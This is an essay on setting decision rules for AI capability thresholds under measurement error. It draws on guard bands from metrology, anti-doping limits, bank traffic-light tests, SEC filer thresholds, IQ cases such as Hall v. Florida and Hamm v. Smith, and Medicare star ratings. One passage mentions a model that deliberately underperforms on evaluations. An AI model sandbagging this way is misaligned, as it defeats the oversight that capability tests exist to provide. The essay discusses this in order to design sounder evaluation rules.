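Suppose the threshold is a score of 50, the standard error is 4 points, and a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The rule should then trigger when there is at least a 10% chance that the model is truly above 50. A normal distribution has 10% of its area more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the rule should trigger at any score from about 44.9 (50 − 1.28 × 4) upwards. At a score of 46, the chance is 16%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.43 and triggering has 0.84. At 43, the chance is only 4%, and doing nothing has the lower expected loss, at 0.36 against 0.96.

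| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act when the probability exceeds | Lowest score that triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 55.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 46.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 44.9 |
| 19 | 5% | 43.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 40.7 |

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may be good enough. If one person thinks a miss is 9 times as bad and another thinks it is 99 times as bad, the scores at which they would have the rule act differ by only about four points, or one standard error.

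### What the calculation assumes

The rule requires someone to estimate, at least roughly, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss could be catastrophic and is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule should trigger action at a probability of 0.01%, or a score of about 35. That score depends on the far tail of the error distribution, which is the part evaluators know least about.

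It also treats every miss as equally harmful, although missing a model at 51 is probably less serious than missing one at 60. If the harm from either mistake instead grows in proportion to the model's distance from the threshold, with each point above counting nine times as much as each point below, the rule should act from about 46.6 rather than 44.9. The starting score is higher because many of the misses that acting at lower scores would prevent are small.

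The second assumption is that the error is normally distributed and its standard error is known. Evaluators who estimate the standard error from a few repeated tests need a larger allowance, because the estimate is itself uncertain. With five repeats, the standard-error multiplier for 10% rises from 1.28 to 1.53, and the lowest triggering score falls to 43.9. Errors also become lopsided when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

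The third is that nobody knew much about the model before the test. The standard guide to comparing measurements with limits, *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012; usually called JCGM 106), calls this "meagre" prior information. Strong prior information can change the answer. If similar models have true scores that average 40 with a standard deviation of 4, that evidence counts as much as the test, and the rule should trigger only at a score of about 53 or higher. If their average is 52 instead, it should trigger from about 41.

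Using such information makes decisions more accurate on average if the prior is sound, but developers and regulators would argue about which models count as similar. Using prior information could also give two developers with the same score different duties. A legal rule may reasonably ignore it for that reason, even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

### Decision rules in measurement

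Laboratories that check products against legal limits have faced this problem for decades, and they use a small set of standard decision rules. To "accept" a product is to declare that it meets the limit. For a capability trigger, the equivalent is to leave a model without the duty. OIML describes three approaches:

- **Simple acceptance.** The laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit. A result almost exactly on the limit has a 50% chance of being wrong whichever way the decision goes. Another name for this is "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes.
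- **Guarded acceptance.** The laboratory accepts only products that are inside the limit by at least the width of a guard band, so few bad products pass.
- **Guarded rejection.** The laboratory rejects only products that are beyond the limit by at least the width of a guard band, so few good products fail.

A capability trigger that acts on scores of 44.9 or higher when the threshold is 50 therefore uses guarded acceptance, with a guard band of 5.1 points.

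ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, gives the error rates for common guard bands. Applied to the same example, they are:

| Decision rule | Guard band, in standard errors | Trigger from | Largest chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 2 | 42.0 | 2.5% that an exempt model is above 50 |
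| Guarded acceptance, ISO 14253-1 (2017) | 1.66 | 43.4 | 5% that an exempt model is above 50 |
| Simple acceptance | 0 | 50.0 | 50% either way |
| Guarded rejection | 2 | 58.0 | 2.5% that a triggered model is below 50 |

A model that scores 47 triggers the policy under the first two rules but is exempt under the last two. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, therefore requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to define its decision rule, document the risk of error and name the rule in its report. If the customer's specification doesn't include a rule, the laboratory has to agree on one with the customer. ILAC expects them to do so before the measurements, since anyone who already knows the result can choose the guard band that gives the answer they want.

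A wider guard band lowers the risk of accepting a faulty item but raises the risk of rejecting a good one. In an example from OIML, a factory makes 100 resistors, 10 of which do not meet the specification, and inspects them with a guard band of half a standard error. One faulty resistor gets through, compared with ten if the factory had shipped everything. But seven of the 16 resistors it rejects (44%) are good.

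These totals depend on the guard band and on how many resistors are close to the limit. If most AI models score far below a threshold, a cautious rule will cause few false alarms. If developers train models to score just below it, borderline cases and mistakes will both be common.

### Who should bear the doubt?

In established systems, which side of the limit the guard band sits on generally depends on how the decision affects people. Authorities usually wait for a result clearly beyond the limit before punishing someone, but often require one clearly within it before granting permission.

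OIML gives the example of a radar with a standard error of 2% and a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only for measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more. By the cost-ratio rule, that is the right choice if fining an innocent driver is 999 times as bad as letting a speeding one go. The police leave a similar margin in breath tests. In England and Wales the legal limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but the police normally charge only drivers with 40 or more.

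The World Anti-Doping Agency's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2019), a Latvian translation of a technical document, requires 95% confidence that an athlete is above the threshold. The decision limit is the threshold plus 1.645 times the largest standard error that a laboratory may have. For salbutamol, an asthma drug, the threshold is 1.0 micrograms per millilitre of urine and the largest permitted standard error is 0.10, which gives 1.1645, rounded to 1.2. Laboratories with better equipment must use the same limit, so an athlete's result does not depend on which laboratory tested the sample.

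A result between 1.0 and 1.2 counts as negative, which gives the athlete the benefit of the doubt, but the laboratory advises the authorities to consider the result when they plan future tests.

This guard band doesn't account for how much the amount of a drug in an athlete's urine can vary, as the cyclist Chris Froome's case shows. A sample he gave during the 2017 Vuelta a España contained 2,000 nanograms of salbutamol per millilitre, or 1,428 after adjusting for how concentrated his urine was, according to Cyclingnews' *More details of Chris Froome's successful salbutamol defence*. The decision limit was 1,200. WADA (2018) nevertheless accepted that the result was consistent with a permitted dose, partly because the amount of the drug in his urine varied so much. Evidence of this variation came from 21 tests during the race, according to *Q&A response to public comments on the proceedings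 involving Mr. Froome* from the UCI, cycling's governing body.

The guard band allowed for errors in measuring the concentration. But the rule was meant to limit the dose, and the same dose can produce very different concentrations. The case was not an isolated one. Eight of the 41 completed cases from 2013 to 2017 in which salbutamol was the only substance ended in acquittal.

Generic medicines are on the other side, because the manufacturer is asking for permission. To show that a generic is bioequivalent to the original, the manufacturer usually gives both to volunteers at different times and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high the concentration peaks. For each measure, it computes the ratio of the generic's average to the original's. The 90% confidence interval for that ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. (The limits look uneven, but 80% is 1/1.25, so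 they are symmetrical for ratios.)

Suppose a study finds that a generic delivers 95% as much of the drug as the original, and the allowed limits are 80% and 125%. If the 90% confidence interval runs from 88% to 103%, the generic passes. If a smaller study gives the same 95% but an interval from 78% to 116%, the generic fails, because the manufacturer has the burden of proof, as in a non-inferiority test. Using the 90% interval is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit, so a generic that is truly at either limit has at most about a 5% chance of approval.

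The limits also depend on the consequences. When small changes in a drug's dose can be dangerous, European regulators narrow the limits to about 90% and 111%.

Neither approach controls both errors. *Calculation of the decision limit (CCα) and the detection capability (CCβ)* (Van Loco, Jànosi and colleagues, 2007) describes how European rules for finding banned substances in farm animals once limited both, by setting a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a clean sample and a 5% chance of missing a contaminated one. Together, the two targets determine how precise the test must be. If measurement errors are normally distributed and their spread is constant, the lowest concentration a laboratory can reliably detect is about four standard errors above the level it treats as clean. For an AI test with a standard error of 4 points, that distance is about 16 points. To get the same error rates for models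 only 8 points apart, a regulator would need a test with half the standard error.

AI triggers resemble both kinds of case. A developer that wants to release a powerful model is asking for something like permission, which supports a guard band below the threshold. If crossing the threshold led to a fine, the case for waiting until the evidence was clear would be stronger. Most of the duties described earlier, such as publishing a safety framework or assessing risks, are not punishments, and a developer that carries them out unnecessarily loses some money and time.

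### Zones instead of a single line

A threshold can trigger several responses, and an unnecessary test does little harm, an unnecessary safeguard does more, and an unnecessary suspension of a release may do a great deal. In the example, a regulator might order more tests at a score of about 41, require safeguards at about 45 and suspend the release only at 50 or above. These scores follow from the cost-ratio rule if failing to act when necessary is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, 9 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard and just as bad as an unnecessary suspension.

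ILAC's version of this has four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of two standard errors, a model would pass below 42, pass conditionally from 42 to 50, fail conditionally from 50 to 58 and fail above 58. The labels show how certain the result is, but a regulator would still have to decide the consequence of each. ISO's *Statistical methods*, a standard for checking measured results against requirements, likewise gives no rule for what to do when a test is inconclusive.

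Bank supervisors do attach consequences to uncertain results. In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, introduced a "traffic-light" test for the models that banks use to predict trading losses. Each model produces a daily figure that losses should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Supervisors count how many days in the past 250 had losses above that figure, and call these days exceptions. An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average, but the number varies by chance.

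The bank is in the green zone with up to four exceptions, the yellow zone with five to nine, and the red zone with ten or more. In the 1996 version, supervisors multiplied the model's estimate of risk by at least 3 to set the bank's required capital. Five exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.4, nine raised it to 3.85, and ten or more raised it to 4. The current version keeps the zones but uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

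The committee chose the boundaries from the binomial distribution. The yellow zone starts at the first number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and the red zone starts at the equivalent number for 99.99%. If the days are independent, the chances of landing in each zone are:

| How often losses really exceed the daily figure | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
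|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% of days | 5.0 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% of days | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

An accurate model almost never ends up in the red zone, so supervisors can presume that a model there is faulty. The yellow zone is ambiguous because about one in nine accurate models lands there, as do about half of the models that produce twice as many exceptions as they should. A bank in the yellow zone can argue that it was unlucky, but its multiplier normally rises unless it can show that its model is sound.

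A model with twice the proper rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone, so a green result doesn't reliably show that a model is accurate. The committee accepted missing many inaccurate models to avoid penalising accurate ones. For a dangerous AI capability, a regulator would probably want to start the yellow zone earlier.

Zones make the mistake at each boundary smaller, but they do not eliminate borderline cases. There are now two boundaries instead of one, and a bank with four exceptions and one with five may have equally good models. Moving from four exceptions to five raised the 1996 multiplier by about 13%, whereas with a single cutoff, one bad day could have decided between approval and rejection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly treated a score near the line as a reason for closer review.

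### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

A model close to a threshold may cross it repeatedly, because developers release updated versions, evaluators repeat their tests, and an index such as Epoch's can change a model's score when new results are added. If the threshold is 50, a model's true score is exactly 50, and each test is independent, two successive tests will fall on opposite sides of the threshold half the time. A developer can't sensibly build and dismantle a safety programme from quarter to quarter as the results change.

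The usual remedy is to set the threshold for leaving a category below the one for entering it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this for public companies. A company becomes a "large accelerated filer" when investors outside the company hold at least $700 million of its shares, and it must then publish its annual report sooner than other companies. It generally keeps that status until the figure falls below $560 million. A company that goes from $710 million to $690 million and back therefore stays in the same category.

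For the AI example, a regulator could set the entry threshold at 50 and the exit threshold at 42. A model with a true score of 50 that had already entered would have about a 2% chance of leaving at each test. However, false alarms would last longer. A model with a true score of 45 has an 11% chance of scoring above 50 on any one test and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in four tests. Once it has entered, it will usually stay for several more tests.

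The SEC proposed a different approach in May 2026. A company would become a large accelerated filer only after reaching $2 billion for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). *More Big News* (2026) adds that the SEC would use the average share price over ten trading days, so one unusual day would affect the figure less. The proposal would also simplify the system. BDO's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status and Extend Disclosure and Reporting Accommodations* explains that earlier changes, including a revenue test for moving between categories, had made a company's status harder to determine.

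Requiring two results in a row reduces false alarms but causes more misses. The model with a true score of 45 would score above 50 on both tests only about 1% of the time. A model with a true score of 55 would do so 80% of the time, compared with 89% for a single test. Waiting a year for the second result may be acceptable for a company's filing deadlines, but a dangerous model could do great harm in that time. A regulator could instead ask for a second test within weeks and require precautions in the meantime. The second test would need new tasks, because otherwise any luck in how evaluators chose the first set would affect both results.

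None of this helps when the threshold is out of date. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* notes that the $700 million threshold originally covered about 18% of companies and now covers 35.4%, because the SEC never updated it. This growth in coverage is a good reason to raise a threshold meant for the largest companies, but not a good reason to raise one for dangerous capabilities, since a model does not become safer when others catch up with it.

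### Do guard bands only move the line?

One objection to guard bands is that, like score bands, they replace one arbitrary line with another. If the legislature had wanted to regulate models that scored 45, it could have set the threshold at 45.

Any rule with a sharp consequence has an arbitrary line somewhere, but a guard band does change which mistakes happen and how often:

| True score | Chance of triggering if the rule acts from 50 | Chance of triggering if it acts from 44.9 |
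|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 45 | 11% | 51% |
| 50 | 50% | 90% |
| 55 | 89% | 99% |

Simple acceptance misses a model exactly at the danger level half the time. The guard band reduces that to 10% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm for about half the models at 45. A legislature can debate those figures openly. If it moved the threshold to 45 without explanation, nobody could tell whether it thought danger began at 45 or thought danger began at 50 and the test was imprecise.

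If a more precise test cuts the standard error from 4 points to 2, the guard band shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.6 and the rule applies at scores of 47.4 and above, whereas a threshold of 45 would stay where it was. A developer whose model is truly at 44 would also benefit, since its chance of a false alarm would fall from 41% to about 4%.

A guard band above the threshold rewards imprecise testing instead, as a clause about clear leads does. If the rule requires 90% certainty, doubling the standard error from 4 to 8 raises the lowest triggering score from 55.1 to 60.3. Such a rule needs a limit on the test's uncertainty. WADA sets one for each substance, and some rules for measuring instruments limit the uncertainty of the check to a third of the instrument's permitted error. A limit is useful even for simple acceptance, because comparing a score directly with the threshold means little when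 the test is very noisy.

A regulator should also check that the threshold does not already include a safety margin. For some hormones the body produces naturally, WADA sets the threshold from measurements of a reference group, which already include measurement error, and adds no guard band. If experts chose 50 for an AI test because they believed danger began at 55, adding a guard band of 5.1 points would count some of the same uncertainty twice.

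### What carries over to AI tests

A regulator can apply the cost-ratio rule to AI models, since the rule needs only a probability and two costs. The regulator can also fix the decision rule before anyone sees the results, and use zones and exit thresholds. The guard band is harder to adopt because it requires knowing how large the error is.

OIML says its methods apply only when an item has a single measurable property with what is, for practical purposes, one true value, and the measurers have corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. The length of a steel block meets these conditions, but an AI model's score often doesn't, because it depends on the instructions, software tools and number of attempts that evaluators give the model. Two competent teams could get 42 and 52 from the same model, and each could be right about its own set-up. A rule can reduce this problem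 by specifying the set-up, but then a developer can honestly score below the threshold on the official test while users get more out of the model with better tools.

Many of the errors also consistently raise or lower a score. A model looks less capable than it is if it has weak tools, gets too few attempts or deliberately underperforms, and more capable than it is if its training data included the test questions. Testing on more questions of the same kind does not reduce any of these errors, and the standard error does not include them.

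Suppose evaluators believe that better tools would raise a model's score by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Combining this with the score's standard error of 4 gives a total standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points. To keep the same 10% probability, the rule should now trigger at a score of about 38.6 instead of 44.9. Most of that change comes from the estimated 5-point gain, a judgement that another evaluator might not share.

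WADA bases the largest errors it permits anti-doping laboratories mainly on tests in which many laboratories analyse shared samples, so these limits include real differences between laboratories. AI evaluators could check such judgements in a similar way, by having several independent teams test the same model against the same written definition of a capability. The spread of their results would usually be a better guide to the error than one team's standard error, although it would miss any mistake that all the teams made.

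The Basel test compares predictions with actual losses, using 250 results a year from each bank. This would be even harder to reproduce for AI, because nobody can check a weapons-related threshold by counting catastrophes. Even for banks, the true error rates can differ from those in the binomial table, because bad days tend to cluster in a crisis. AI tasks that test closely related skills cause the same problem.

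For many AI tests, experts have not agreed on an error model, so an exact guard band would be false precision. A regulator could instead ask several evaluators for the probability that the model is above the threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule should trigger when that probability is above 10%. Answers ranging from 15% to 40% would all meet that test. If they range from 3% to 30%, they fall on both sides of the cut-off, and the rule needs a default. The same nine-to-one weighting would favour precautions during further testing, as long as they impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

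## How have courts, examiners and health regulators treated scores near a cut-off?

Courts and regulators have mostly kept their cut-offs and argued about what else may count when a score is near one. In American death-penalty cases, a defendant whose IQ score is slightly above 70 can present other evidence of intellectual disability. In Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, a score slightly below a cut-off gets the lower rating, and in 2025 a court upheld a rating that missed the next level by 0.0004 of a star. Examiners focus on measuring how often a second test would give a different result.

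### How reliable is one exam result?

A candidate who took many equivalent versions of an exam would get somewhat different scores. The average of those scores is the candidate's "true score", and the standard error of measurement is the typical distance between the true score and the score on one version. This standard error is the *SD* × √(1 − *r*) term in the hiring-band formula, where *r* is the test's reliability.

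IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With a reliability of 0.97, the standard error is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points, and a 95% interval extends about 5 points on either side of the score. With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval extends about 9 points each way.

Classification consistency is the share of people who would land on the same side of a cut-off if they took two equivalent versions. It depends heavily on how close they are to the cut-off. For a cut-off of 70 and a standard error of 2.6 points:

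| True score | Chance of scoring 70 or below | Chance that two versions agree |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 72 | 22% | 66% |
| 75 | 3% | 95% |
| 80 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% |

If the whole population took two versions of this test, about 99% of people would score on the same side of 70 both times. But only 2.3% would score below 70 on the first version, and nearly a quarter of them would score above 70 on the second. An evaluator could likewise report 99% consistency for an AI threshold because most models are far from it, even if the results for the few models near it were close to chance.

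Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, anyone who uses a test to classify people should report the standard error around each cut-off and the percentage of people whom a repeat of the test would classify the same way. They should also document how and why they chose the cut-off. The *Standards* set no minimum reliability, but they call for more precision as the consequences become more serious. A school making a major decision about a pupil should also consider relevant information beyond a single test score.

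### Hall v. Florida

The leading decision on measurement error is the US Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014). In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court had banned the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to decide how to identify them. Clinicians looked for significantly below-average intellectual functioning, difficulty coping with everyday life ("adaptive deficits"), and the appearance of both in childhood.

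Florida's law defined the first of these as an IQ score at least two standard deviations below the mean, which meant 70 or below. Under the state courts' interpretation, a defendant without such a score could not present any other evidence of intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row for a 1978 murder, had taken nine IQ tests over 40 years. The sentencing court excluded two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven from 71 to 80. His school records showed that teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, but Florida's rule prevented the courts from considering them.

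The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Florida's strict IQ cut-off of 70 was unconstitutional. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Florida treated a score as conclusive, although experts would consider other evidence, and as exact, although the test's designers treated it as a range. A score of 71, for example, generally reflects a range of 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. He also counted at most nine states with a strict cut-off of 70. In the other 41, a score of 71 would not automatically make someone eligible for execution.

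The Court held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present further evidence, including of adaptive deficits. It did not move the cut-off or decide that Hall was disabled. A guard band would instead change the outcome for everyone who scored within the margin.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hall*, argued that 19 of Kennedy's 41 states had abolished or long suspended the death penalty, and so had never had to choose a method for identifying disabled defendants. Of the other 31 US states, by his count, 12 considered the standard error, 10 did not require it, and 9 had taken no clear position. He also objected to the Court's use of 75 as the upper end of the margin, because Hall's latest test had a standard error of only 2.16 points, so a 5-point margin was more than two standard errors.

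Alito's most important objection concerned the burden of proof. A state may require defendants to prove that they are more likely than not to be disabled, but he argued that the majority's approach would let them meet the IQ requirement when the chance that they actually meet it is far below 50%. For a defendant who scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2 points, he calculated a 17% chance that the true score is 70 or below. At 74, the chance is about 2.5%.

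Those percentages assume that nothing else is known about the defendant. If the defendant were a random member of the population, the chance for a score of 72 would be only about 10%, because true scores near 70 are rarer than slightly higher ones. But defendants who raise this claim are not a random sample, and many have school or medical records that point to disability. The objection would still be very strong if an interval that reached 70 were enough to win the case, but in *Hall* it only let the defendant present more evidence.

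Alito also argued that Florida already allowed for error by letting defendants take several tests. This argument is stronger than the majority acknowledged. Since one score of 70 or below was enough to proceed, a defendant with a true score of 70 would have an 87.5% chance of qualifying at least once in three independent tests. Even a defendant with a true score of 72 would have a 53% chance. But extra tests help only if their errors are independent, and Kennedy noted that a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar wrong scores.

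### Moore v. Texas and Hamm v. Smith

The opinions in the US Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) discuss an intermediate case, *Moore v. Texas* (2017). A Texas court rejected five of Bobby Moore's IQ scores as unreliable, which left scores of 74 and 78. With its standard error, the 74 gave a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court disregarded the lower part of this range because Moore had probably made little effort and might have been depressed, which would have lowered his score. The Supreme Court held that such factors "cannot narrow the test-specific standard-error range", so the Texas court had to go on to consider his adaptive deficits.

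The Supreme Court was statistically right that further sources of error do not make a measurement more precise. But evidence of poor effort is still relevant because it suggests that the whole range should move up and widen, as with the earlier allowance for an AI model tested with weak software tools.

Joseph Smith, convicted of a 1997 murder in Alabama, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. Alabama requires a defendant claiming intellectual disability to prove that his IQ is more likely than not 70 or below. A federal trial court called the case close because his score of 72 could mean an IQ as low as 69. It then considered Smith's schooling and daily life, and in 2021 found him intellectually disabled.

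The federal appeals court agreed in 2023, but seemed to suggest that it was enough for the range around the lowest score to extend down to 70. In 2024, the Supreme Court asked it to clarify. The appeals court replied that it had taken a "holistic" approach to all the evidence and again ruled for Smith. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide how courts should weigh several IQ scores.

On May 21, 2026, after hearing the case, the US Supreme Court dismissed it in one sentence as "improvidently granted", meaning the justices should not have taken it. The vote was five to four, according to Oyez, a site that summarises the Court's cases. The ruling in Smith's favour stands, but the question remains unresolved (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

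Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that she had voted to dismiss because all the parties agreed that the Constitution did not require any single formula. Alabama had not argued for one in the lower courts, and none of the experts, including Alabama's own, had combined Smith's scores mathematically. She also saw little sign that the lower courts were confused, since Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts evaluated multiple scores.

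Alito, in dissent, called it "indefensible" to rely on the lower end of the lowest score. Under that approach, a person with eleven scores from the 80s to 100 and one of 71 could not lose on IQ alone. He named three acceptable methods: a composite score, the median if the scores' 95% intervals overlap, and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Alabama had also suggested the average, the highest score or the overlap between the scores' ranges. Smith's scores give these results:

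| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the lowest score's range | 69 |
| Lowest score | 72 |
| Composite score, if the tests have an average correlation of 0.9 | 73.5 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the ranges, at 5 points either side of each score | 73 to 77 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Only the method that Alito criticised gives a figure of 70 or below, and it becomes easier to satisfy with each extra test. With a standard error of 2.6 points, the lowest of five scores averages about 3 points below the true score, so someone with a true IQ of 75 would typically have a lowest score of 72. An AI rule that applied whenever any benchmark's interval reached the threshold would likewise become easier to trigger with each extra benchmark, so developers could reduce their chance of triggering it by running fewer.

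The overlap method is also flawed, because the overlap shrinks as the scores disagree more, which makes the result look more precise. The highest score is unreliable too. Alito cited experts who say that higher scores are more accurate because illness or low effort can lower a score but nothing can raise it. The majority in *Hall*, however, had listed lucky guesses and practice from earlier tests among the sources of error. Random error alone also makes the highest of five scores about 3 points too high on average.

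The composite is the most rigorous of these methods. It is further from 100 than the average because scoring well below the mean on five tests is rarer than scoring that far below on one. But its result still depends on what counts as error. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.97. If only the random error within each test counts, the 95% interval is 71.1 to 75.9, and Smith's claim would fail under Alito's approach. If differences between the tests also count, the interval widens to 69.2 to 77.9 and includes 70. A regulator that combines AI benchmarks must also decide whether to count differences between them as error.

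Regression to the mean normally puts the estimate of a person's true score closer to 100 than the observed score. With a reliability of 0.97, the best estimate for someone who scores 74 is about 74.8. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities told the Court that when several scores are far below 100, regression to the mean makes the true score likely to be even lower. That conclusion does hold for a composite of the scores, which puts Smith about a point below his average. The two adjustments are similar in size but go in opposite directions, so a court needs to know which quantity an expert is estimating.

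A month after *Hamm*, the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reported that he is likely to be executed even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible for execution. A defendant with the right to present further evidence can therefore still lose, even when the experts agree.

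### Why five scores can share one error

Averaging several tests reduces random error because high and low errors partly cancel. It does nothing about an error that affects every test in the same way. If each test has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and all the tests share another error with standard deviation *τ*, the standard error of the average of *k* tests is

√(*τ*² + *σ*²/*k*)

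An example of a shared error is a set of IQ tests that all compare people with an out-of-date sample of the population. Suppose the random error is 2.6 points and the shared error is 3:

| Number of tests | Standard error with random error only | Standard error with the shared error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 3.97 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.22 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 3.01 |

Smith's average of 74.6 is 4.6 points above the cut-off. If the only error were random, someone with a true score of 70 would average 74.6 or more on five tests less than once in 20,000 times. Including the shared error, it would happen about once in 13 times.

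Smith's five scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, about what random error alone would produce. A shared error would have moved all five scores together and left that spread unchanged, so their consistency does not show that the shared error is small.

Shared error is a reason to doubt scores near the cut-off, but much less of a reason to doubt those far from it, because very large shared errors are also unlikely. With the figures above, an average of 90 on five tests would be more than six standard errors from 70. Alito therefore went too far in *Hall* when he replied that if repeated tests could all be wrong, even scores of 90 or 100 would prove nothing.

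AI benchmarks also share errors, for example when an evaluator runs a model on all of them with the same weak agent software. If the threshold is 50 and five benchmarks run this way give scores of 46, 47, 47, 48 and 47, their agreement makes 47 a good estimate of how the model performs with that software, but provides little evidence of what it could do with better software.

### How Medicare turns scores into half-stars

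Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to ordinary Medicare. The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), rates each insurer's contracts from one to five stars. For large insurers, half a star can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Elevance Health, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025) describes the main steps:

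1. CMS scores each contract on about 30 measures, using patient surveys, medical records and administrative data.
2. It converts each score into a whole number of stars. For patient surveys, a formula combines the contract's percentile, the reliability of the data, and the distance from the national average in standard errors.
3. For other measures, an algorithm looks for gaps between clusters of scores and puts four cut-offs there. To keep the cut-offs stable, CMS divides the scores randomly into ten groups, runs the algorithm ten times with a different group left out each time, and averages the results.
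4. CMS takes a weighted average of the stars, calculates it to at least six decimal places, and rounds it to the nearest half-star.

CMS allows for uncertainty in the early steps of calculating its star ratings but not in the last one. On a survey measure, for example, a contract can get one star only if its score is below the 15th percentile and also significantly below the national average. CMS applies no such test to the overall rating, even though that rating determines the payments.

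One of Elevance Health's Medicare Advantage contracts had an overall score of 3.749565 for 2025. CMS gave it 3.5 stars because it fell 0.000435 short of 3.75, the cut-off for 4 stars. If 30 measures counted equally, one more star on any of them would have added 0.033, about 77 times the shortfall. Elevance put its loss at $375 million or more, according to Becker's *Elevance loses Medicare Advantage star ratings challenge*.

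The result depended on how many decimal places CMS kept before rounding to the nearest half-star. With two or three, the score becomes 3.75 and rounds up to 4. With one (3.7) or four (3.7496), it rounds down to 3.5. Elevance Health (2024) pointed out in its complaint that CMS's rule was in agency guidance rather than in a formal regulation.

Elevance also argued that six decimal places implied a precision that the ratings did not have. The random groups in step 3 depend on a starting number, or "seed", and a different seed could put the scores in different groups and move the cut-offs slightly. CMS uses the same seed, 8,675,309, every year. This prevents it from choosing one that favours a particular insurer, but does not make the sixth decimal place meaningful.

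In August 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for CMS on every claim in Elevance Health's suit over Medicare Advantage star ratings. The judge wrote that a federal court is not "well suited to second guess" a process that involves advanced statistics, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Elevance Health loses Medicare Advantage star ratings suit to CMS*. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dismissed Elevance's appeal in November 2025 at both sides' request, according to its *Elevance Health, Incorporated v. Kennedy* (2025).

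UnitedHealthcare had more success in a dispute about one telephone call. CMS has test callers ring insurers' call centres to check whether customers who speak little English can get help, and a single unsuccessful call rules out five stars on that measure. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas recounts in *UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas, Inc. v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2024) that a French-speaking caller reached the call centre, said "Hello?" once, and stayed on a silent line until the centre ended the call after about eight minutes. CMS marked the call as unsuccessful. The measure fell from five stars to four, which lowered several plans' overall ratings by half a star.

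The court ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call. CMS's guidelines required the caller to ask an introductory question, and the representative's answer determined the result, but this caller never asked it. In January 2025, CMS planned to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Medicare Agency to Appeal UnitedHealth ‘Star Rating’ Decision* (2025).

The court did not object to letting one bad call decide the measure, although that makes the result very sensitive to chance. A call centre that handles 99% of calls correctly will fail at least one of 50 test calls about 39% of the time. UnitedHealthcare won because CMS had departed from its published procedure, while Elevance lost, even though the gap was small, because the judge found that CMS had stayed within its rules. A developer challenging an AI rating in an American court would probably also do better by finding a mistake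 in the testing procedure than by arguing that its score was close to the threshold.

Other insurers have also won on procedure. In June 2024, a judge ordered CMS to recalculate the rating of another Elevance plan in a dispute over how it removed extreme scores before setting cut-offs, according to Becker's *Elevance Health gets partial victory in star ratings lawsuit*. After losing a case against the insurer Clover in 2026, CMS announced it would recalculate every insurer's rating using only the kinds of data the law authorises, as Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars* reports. Recalculation can therefore change a published score by more than the gap that decided the rating, even when the insurer's performance has not changed.

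### What happens after a near miss

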